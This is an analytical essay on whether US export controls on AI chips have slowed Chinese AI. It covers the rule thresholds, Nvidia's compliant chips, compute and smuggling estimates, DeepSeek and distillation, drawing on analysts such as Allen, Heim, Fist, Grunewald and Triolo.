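# Do US chip export controls slow Chinese AI? The debate between Gregory Allen, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Erich Grunewald and Paul Triolo

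## What the chip controls restrict and who disagrees about them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Gregory Allen, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald argue that these controls can slow Chinese AI if officials write them better and enforce them more strictly. Paul Triolo and other critics argue that the controls have barely slowed Chinese AI, have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry, and have cost American firms more than the United States has gained.

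### From design software to finished chip

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few such operations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a descendant of the graphics processors (GPUs) in video game machines, handles thousands. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, requires thousands of chips wired together and constantly passing results to one another. A developer's compute (the computing power for training models, running experiments and serving users) therefore depends on three speeds, all of which have given the drafters of the controls trouble: how fast each chip calculates, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and how fast it fetches numbers from memory.

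Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of such chips, own no factories. Their engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software, mainly from three US-based firms: Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics (owned by Germany's Siemens). A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, then prints the design onto silicon with equipment from a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

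The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits in the same package. Without it, the chip runs far below capacity. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), a conversation published in the ChinaTalk newsletter, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put memory at roughly half the manufacturing cost of an AI chip. Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access.

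### Four linked denials

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released its rules on October 7, 2022. Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, analyzed them that month in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The paper begins with an objection to an earlier restriction. Five weeks before the rules came out, the government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best chips to China. Critics replied that the lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, giving them the customers they had always lacked to catch up with Nvidia. Allen agreed that a ban on chips alone would strengthen these competitors. He read the October rules as the government's answer to this problem, a set of four restrictions that each block a workaround left open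 by the one before.

The controls start with finished AI chips. Selling China any chip above a set performance level requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement works as a ban. It applies to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Allen attributed that breadth to an earlier failure. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies.

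A Chinese firm might then design a substitute. Some 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations were already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and could not buy American design software. A firm with pirated or older software would still need a factory to make its chips. BIS restricted access to factories through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so no factory, even in Taiwan, may make high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer without a licence.

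China could still make its own chip designs in its own factories, so the rules also restrict the equipment those factories use. The thresholds are 16 nanometres for logic chips, 18 nanometres for DRAM (a computer's working memory) and 128 layers for NAND (its storage). The figure for logic chips is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller is newer. Americans also may not service the restricted production lines. To keep China from building its own equipment, the rules deny it the American components such machines need. Allen considered the American advantage in these components by far the most durable.

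Allen described the controls as a whole as "strangling with an intent to kill". But if equipment leaks through, the chip ban just gives Chinese chip designers more customers, as the September critics said. Allen drew that conclusion himself in a late 2023 interview with The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy. He argued that selling China either nearly everything or nearly nothing would be a consistent policy, but that threatening to cut China off while still selling it the tools to become independent was "the worst of all possible worlds". He thought the October 2022 rules had in practice come close to that.

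### What the government said it wanted

Allen wrote about the future of Chinese AI, but the official text gives a military purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes its aim as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization" and names nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance as concerns. Commercial AI is included because of what American officials call military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. The argument is that if the army can use any company's computers, only a countrywide rule will work. Triolo responds that every military uses civilian technology.

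In autumn 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. He also dropped the earlier sliding scale, which had allowed China better technology as the frontier advanced but kept it a set distance behind. The United States would now seek as large a lead as possible. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026) that these ideas were never compatible, because officials went on to treat semiconductors, AI, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, and the yard grew to include whole supply chains. He adds that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules.

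One of his examples is the 16-nanometre line. He points out that nobody in the industry thought of 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced in 2022, when the leading factories were at 7 and 5. That seems right, but the line looks less arbitrary when compared with what China could make. SMIC, the country's most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Whether "advanced" should mean advanced for the world or for China depends on the purpose of the controls, which the two camps disagree about.

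### How a performance threshold works, and how Nvidia got under it

A performance threshold is the technical limit above which a chip needs a licence for export to China. Under the 2022 version, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The processing score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is just enough to meet that part of the threshold.

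Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training when the rules came out, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. It meets both conditions, so it needs a licence. Nvidia then brought out the A800, which has the same processing power and therefore the same score. Its transfer rate is 400 gigabytes per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, so it didn't meet the second condition and Nvidia could sell it freely in China. Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

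BIS chose a two-part test to catch chips meant for linking together in data centres and leave game consoles alone. According to government sources in Allen's 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop anything better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a defective part after manufacture and still sell the rest. Nvidia turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing the fuses that governed the connection speed. The H800 took minor re-engineering.

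The October 2023 rules removed the transfer rate from the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explained that a chip would now need a licence if it exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density threshold, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the processing limit, to match one large chip. The A800, with a processing score of 4,992, exceeded the processing threshold and so now needed a licence.

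BIS also added a grey zone below the outright limit, in which the seller must notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needs a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, the zone covers chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a score of 2,368, which is too low for the first range, and its density of about 2.9 is too low for the second. The H20 was a much weaker processor than the H800, but it had plenty of fast memory, which the 2023 test did not limit. Fast memory is what a chip needs most when it is answering users' questions rather than training a model.

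Heim criticises the delay in fixing the October 2022 rules. He and Ashley Lin wrote in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of issuing the rules but banned the H800 only in October 2023. Allen's sources, former officials, give a similar date for that recognition, December 2022. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, though not all of that was for AI chips. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, date the real restrictions on AI chips from October 2023. If they are right, the Chinese models of 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek's, provide little evidence of what working controls would do.

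Replying to industry comments in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that it had to act fast in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That may excuse a badly drawn threshold, but it does not explain why fixing it took twelve months.

Chinese firms have also found gaps in the controls. According to Patel, the memory maker CXMT relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5 nanometres to put it above the 18-nanometre threshold.

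### The rules since 2023

- December 2024: BIS restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, extends the foreign direct product rule to far more chipmaking equipment and adds many Chinese firms to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration drops that May.
- April 2025: The government stops sales of the H20, then lets them resume within months for a 15 percent fee, a reversal that Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed on ChinaTalk.
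- December 2025: President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, with conditions that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), include testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff.
- November 2026: BIS issues a rule against remote access, the renting of chips in data centres abroad, on a date that Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, gives as November 16.

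The US has both tightened and loosened the controls, and their future direction is undecided. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group note of December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a government choosing between bargaining over the controls with China and enforcing them in earnest, and they expect something in the middle.

### The five analysts

Allen came to CSIS from the Pentagon's AI office and was running the think tank's AI centre when The Wire China interviewed him in 2023. He studies the whole chip supply chain, especially equipment and Huawei. Heim studies how much compute AI needs, who has it and how governments might use it as leverage. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then led compute research in a technology and security centre at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. By early 2026 The Wire China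 was describing him as an independent analyst.

Fist and Grunewald are best known in this debate for their work on smuggling, which they wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Fist was then a fellow. Fist later joined the Institute for Progress, whose paper *The H20 Problem* urged BIS to stop shipments of the H20 shortly before news came that the government had done so. Grunewald is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads on technology policy, and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

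Both sides have interests in the debate. Triolo's firm advises companies, and companies that sell to China have money at stake in the rules. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the CNAS smuggling paper. Researchers also do not always agree with the best-known authors at their own institutions. At CSIS, Wessner argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

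The camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. When the December 2024 rules came out, Allen complained that they ran to more than 200 pages, came too late to prevent stockpiling, and belonged to a system that was updated once a year while Chinese buyers looked for loopholes constantly. Lin and Heim also criticized the delay, noting that reports of a ban on memory had circulated since July 2024 and that China used the five months to stock up. They wanted BIS to have more staff and more engineers. Triolo wants a standing panel of technical advisers and regular updates to the thresholds. He calls export controls worth keeping for a narrow set of frontier technologies.

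Triolo would lift the memory controls altogether and move the threshold for restricting chipmaking equipment from 16 nanometres to 3 or 2. He would count only Nvidia's Rubin generation, due late in 2026, or even Feynman, due in 2028, as cutting-edge. Read literally, that definition would let China buy Blackwell, the generation that American AI companies were installing through 2026.

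## Whether limits on compute slow Chinese frontier AI

Both sides use "slowed" to mean three different things when they argue about whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The first is the model lag, the time it takes the best Chinese model to reach the scores of an earlier American one. The second is the compute gap, the ratio of the compute available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. The third is the distance between Chinese AI today and where it would be if the United States had never imposed controls. Each can change without the others. A Chinese lab could match the best American model while China as a whole had a tenth as much compute as the United States, and neither fact would show how far the lab would have got with free access to chips. Critics mostly cite the model lag, Heim prefers the compute gap, and Allen's main reply to the critics is about the third meaning.

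### The argument in four steps

Put together, Heim's and Allen's writings make this argument:

1. What an AI developer can achieve depends on its compute for training models, running experiments and serving users.
2. Chinese developers cannot get as much compute as American ones without chips that depend on American designs or equipment.
3. Controls on those chips therefore widen the compute gap.
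4. After a delay, the wider compute gap becomes a wider gap in what the two countries can do with AI.

Training is the most familiar use of compute. In his CSIS report, Allen cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that computing resources have grown about 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms add another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 13.8. Lin and Heim write in their RAND commentary that the compute needed for a given result has halved about every eight months for 12 years, a roughly 262,000-fold reduction. Chips still matter as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm helps every lab that has it. A small lab can use it to reproduce last year's best model with relatively little compute, but a lab with far more chips can use it to train a model better than any yet made.

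Experiments use compute too. Lin and Heim compare AI development to chemistry, where a lab tries many mixtures and discards most of them before it finds the formula. Serving users takes the largest share, typically 60 to 80 percent of a company's compute, according to Heim and Huang. It brings in revenue, and the answers can become training data for the next model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have increased the need for compute because they do better with more of it per answer.

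Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips to domestic ones for training for at least the next few years. The equipment controls make Chinese chips expensive to produce in large numbers, and the software for them is unstable and poorly documented. Heim estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with a higher electricity bill and harder engineering. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is more optimistic. According to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026), he told investors in November 2026 that the company's own chips can already support training very large models. But he also expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, and Heim and Allen's argument is about the quantity of chips as much as their quality.

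Allen adds that the controls widen the gap in compute by leaving more chips for American buyers as well as fewer for China. Nvidia has been unable to make enough chips to meet demand since 2022, so a chip it cannot sell in China goes to another customer, usually an American one. American buyers would no longer gain in this way if Nvidia could make enough chips for everyone.

### How much compute China has

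ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the chips that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, made or rented. It measured them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing capacity relative to that of one Nvidia H100.

| Source of the compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
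| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Epoch AI's figures put the world total at about 20 million. If American firms could use everything that Chinese firms did not, they would have about six times as much compute, or about ten times as much if the rented chips are excluded. Heim's 2025 commentary also gave a ratio of roughly ten, but its own chart put the American share at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio closer to six.

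Nick Corvino, in a companion article for ChinaTalk, started from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He calculated that China needed at least 558,000 to train and serve its models, then assumed that it uses only 20 percent of its total capacity at any time. The match depends on that assumption, which makes it less convincing. At 40 percent, his estimate would have been 1.4 million.

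### Why the effect would come late

Export controls block new purchases but don't affect chips already in China. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the Chinese lab DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. Chinese customers also bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, by ChinaTalk's count, in the year when those chips could legally be sold to China. These chips were close to the best available, and a lab that owned them could keep training competitive models for some time.

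The disadvantage grows as new generations of chips come out. One B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so an American company that replaces its chips gains computing power over a Chinese one that cannot. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that Chinese firms were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American firms were building for hundreds of thousands. They expected the real test of the controls to come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading. Allen also expected most of the effect to come later, with the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in compute.

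This is plausible but also convenient for supporters of the controls, who can dismiss any Chinese success as having come too early unless they say when the controls should take effect. If we count from October 2023, as Heim and Huang do, the controls had had three years to work by late 2026.

Heim predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year but that the United States would keep its advantage, so his position does not require the model lag to grow. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still build a flagship product, but it cannot build many products or supply many customers. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their top models, so a Chinese lab that concentrates its chips can keep up on one model. On this view, having less compute means that China has fewer labs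 at the frontier and that those labs can test fewer ideas and serve fewer users. Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote workers, and with ten times the compute, the American economy could employ ten times as many.

This version of the argument is consistent with Chinese models matching American ones, but it claims less for the controls than the policy aimed to achieve. Sullivan wanted as large a technological lead as possible, and a country can have more AI workers than its rival without having better ones. The difference matters for security. Heim and Huang note that limits on compute could obstruct uses that need a great deal of it, such as mass surveillance, but would do less to stop something a single user can run.

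### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Allen judged its models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia's market value dropped by more than $600 billion in a day. Lin and Heim attributed the fall to R1's low price and the apparently tiny cost of training V3.

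DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. On the roughly 2,000 chips that Heim and Huang mention, it would take about 58 days.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure covered only the final, successful run. It excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments, the staff, the data, the buildings and the cost of serving users. Allen cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. That total would overstate the cost of V3, since the same servers can train many models, but a rival would need much more than $5.6 million to repeat the work.

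John Villasenor made the critics' case in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. American engineers have so many chips that they feel little pressure to use them well, he wrote, while DeepSeek's engineers could not solve their problems by adding hardware and had to find efficient methods. Once China also makes its own leading chips, he argued, it will have both the hardware and the better algorithms. Villasenor made this conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. They probably are, but they cover much less than the full cost of developing such a model.

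Allen replies that every leading AI company pursues efficiency because it saves money, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed. Lin and Heim add that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek learned to economise because it first had a lot of compute to experiment with. These are good replies to the claim that the controls helped China overall, but they don't refute the weaker claim, which Allen accepts, that scarcity changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. Many of V3's techniques suit chips with slow connections to one another, which is one reason to believe that DeepSeek did use H800s.

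In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang had a reason to complain about the bans because he wanted chips, but he said this months before DeepSeek became famous and the debate over the controls came to focus on it.

Supporters also quote Liang as saying that Chinese firms need two to four times the compute for the same results, but they overstate what this shows. Allen attributes the difference to using the H800 instead of the H100. In the longer quotation that Heim and Huang give, half of the fourfold figure comes from data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data), which depends more on training methods than on chips.

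DeepSeek's trouble after the launch fits Heim's account better. The company suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it lacked the compute to serve new users. Eighteen months later, Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, also paused new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). But shortages alone do not prove that the controls are responsible. OpenAI could buy any chip on the market, and it still had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model in 2025 because it lacked GPUs.

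### What has been slowed?

Triolo asks what exactly the controls have slowed, given that strong Chinese models keep appearing. A recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

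Allen replies that critics should ask how much further along China would be if the controls didn't exist. He says that before the rules, leading Chinese firms produced more AI patents than American firms, published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres. He thinks it entirely possible that China would already be ahead without the controls.

Chinese AI might have advanced faster without export controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened. An analyst would need to know how many chips Chinese firms would have bought when Nvidia could not meet all demand, and how they would have used them. A Brookings analysis attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs partly to limited capital, and notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese firms might therefore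 have fallen behind even without the controls, although they may be spending less because they are not allowed to buy the chips they want.

Triolo's complaint that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis in 2022 is strongest on this question. Such an analysis would have had to predict Chinese progress with and without the rules, and analysts could now check its predictions against what happened.

He also objects that nobody has shown a decisive military use for this AI, although military modernization was the official reason for the controls. Armed forces keep such uses secret, so the lack of public evidence is not conclusive, but the burden of proof is on the government because it made the claim. A short lag in released models also may not protect much, since some attacks need one capable model rather than millions of AI workers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that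 GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

### The record at the end of 2026

The best recent figures for the model lag cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many leading Chinese models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how long these models take to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind even though Amazon has plenty of chips, so a lag between open and closed models need not come from a lack of compute.

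Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, but its October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity alone was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which developers cannot train on, even by accident. All these estimates leave out unreleased American models, a problem Heim and Huang warned about in 2025, so the true lag is probably longer.

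When the frontier moves fast, even a six- or tenfold gap in compute can amount to a lag of only months. Suppose that compute and algorithms together still improve 13.8-fold a year, that both countries use the same algorithms, and that the quality of the best model depends on total compute. A country with a sixth of the compute would then be log 6 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.68 years behind, or about eight months. With a tenth, it would be about ten and a half months behind. Most measured lags are shorter than these estimates, which fits both Heim's idea that Chinese labs concentrate their chips on a few models and the possibility that they get help from elsewhere.

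One source of help is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, which gives the developer some of the benefit of the compute behind the better model without having to own it. Early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were, which Allen considers strong evidence of distillation. According to a summary in the *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online index of research on the company, a 2026 Anthropic report counted more than 16 million conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used for distillation, held through more than 24,000 fake accounts. If American companies block distillation, the model lag can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't change.

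They tried to in 2026, and Chinese labs were then quiet for two months. She Zongming (2026) asked in the commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had saved the reputation of Chinese models, and took its release as proof that they do not depend wholly on distillation. That seems fair, but the release doesn't show how much earlier distillation had helped, and K3.1 Pro was an upgrade of a model that Moonshot already had.

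Chips that reach Chinese labs despite the controls also confuse the comparison. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that renting from American cloud companies could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. A strong model trained on rented or smuggled chips is evidence that the controls leak, but not that China can do without the chips.

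The remote access rule of November 2026 is therefore a better test, because it took away compute that Chinese labs were using. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes him as saying everyone in China now had less advanced compute to work with. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

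These are forecasts made within days of the rule, and the distillation crackdown affects some of the same companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could now push the release into 2027.

Tencent's account also differs from what Heim and Huang expected. They thought controls would have little effect on individual training runs and more on serving users. Tencent reports that its cloud business mostly serves existing models, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips is enough, but that training the next model will take longer.

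## How many chips reach China anyway, and what that shows

Chinese companies have obtained a great deal of American compute legally. Nvidia sold them weaker chips, such as the H20, that stayed under the performance thresholds. Chinese companies also had remote access to chips in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Diversion and smuggling are illegal. Diversion is redirecting lawfully sold chips to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them, and smuggling is moving restricted chips into China. The two usually happen together. A company elsewhere in Asia buys the chips, which then end up with someone in China.

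Only the illegal trade is evidence of how well the controls are enforced. Perfect enforcement would have stopped the smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's count but not the rented ones, which were legal and more than twice as numerous.

### From 12,500 chips to 140,000

In 2023, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as a small problem that might grow. That October, Fist and Grunewald estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024.

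In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median was about 140,000, 11 times the figure in their forecast. Smuggled chips would then have made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent. For compute used to serve users, the median is 6 percent, because China could legally buy the H20, which is good at that work. Reuters reported that Nvidia shipped a million H20s in 2024.

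Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist infer the total from several kinds of evidence. China has a long record of getting around American export rules, and its AI developers want Nvidia chips. Two of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Six news outlets reported large smuggling deals, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

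Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a chip listing. If every seller had that much, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips, which matches the authors' figure of around 100,000. But only some sellers gave a number, and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

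The reported prices may worry supporters of the controls more than the listings do. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks, so the ban was a fairly small obstacle for buyers who could use this market. It is less clear how many buyers could. Semafor, summarising a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the quantities could supply a start-up or a small research institution but not a tech giant.

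### How the model gets to 140,000

Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 vendors advertising restricted chips. Grunewald and Fist thought the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

Since both numbers are uncertain by multiples, the natural midpoint of each range is the geometric one, the square root of the low end times the high end:

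- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Total: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

The full model draws values at random from such ranges many times and records the spread of results. It also includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips directly, bypassing small resellers, and pass some of them on. Grunewald and Fist assume that one to ten such companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. The midpoints of those ranges multiply to about 63,000 chips. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the resellers mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that their framework is wrong. The median result is somewhat above 118,000 chips.

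The weak point is sales per vendor. The top of that range is 59 times the bottom, while the range for the number of vendors is only fourfold. Grunewald and Fist estimate from news reports that vendors sell an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. At 200 each, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips, hardly more than the 2023 forecast. They went higher because single deals had run to 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest operations may be the best at avoiding reporters. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on sellers nobody has seen. They call it an extrapolation, not a sum of confirmed cases.

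### A second estimate from the export side

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) makes two estimates of chip smuggling, one from chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other from chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should agree. The figures are cumulative through 2025.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
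|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's compute, leaving out chips rented abroad.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. Its median assumption is that 25 percent of diversion has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same study gives 10 to 60).

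This detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. The median estimate of 530,000 implies that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. The total would be about 165,000 if 80 percent of diversion has come to light, but 1.3 million if only 10 percent has. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on its estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

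The resale estimate uses Grunewald and Fist's range for the number of vendors in 2024 and nearly the same range for sales per vendor. It widens both ranges for parts of 2025 and adds chips that buyers import without a reseller. Because it relies on their inputs, its agreement with their work is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents also starts from their 2024 figure. The diversion estimate adds new evidence and gives a total of the same order of magnitude, but about 250,000 of its 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents come from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed.

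Public records confirm far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions over about half a year. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a few hundred H100s. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips identified in the documents. That is surely right, but estimates of several hundred thousand chips still rest mostly on inference.

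### Weak enforcement or unworkable rules?

Grunewald and Fist blame the smuggling on BIS being too small for its job. It had $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024, while they estimate that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million. One American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Allen made the same complaint in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. He wrote that BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police exports of every kind of sensitive civilian technology, to Russia and Iran as well as China.

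They think the problem is fixable because so few companies are involved. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market, nearly all smuggled chips are probably Nvidia's, and a handful of firms build the servers. Even in 2023, when anyone in China could buy banned chips through a social media app, Schneider, Fist and Heim argued in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that it was not necessarily too late and proposed targeted checks on buyers.

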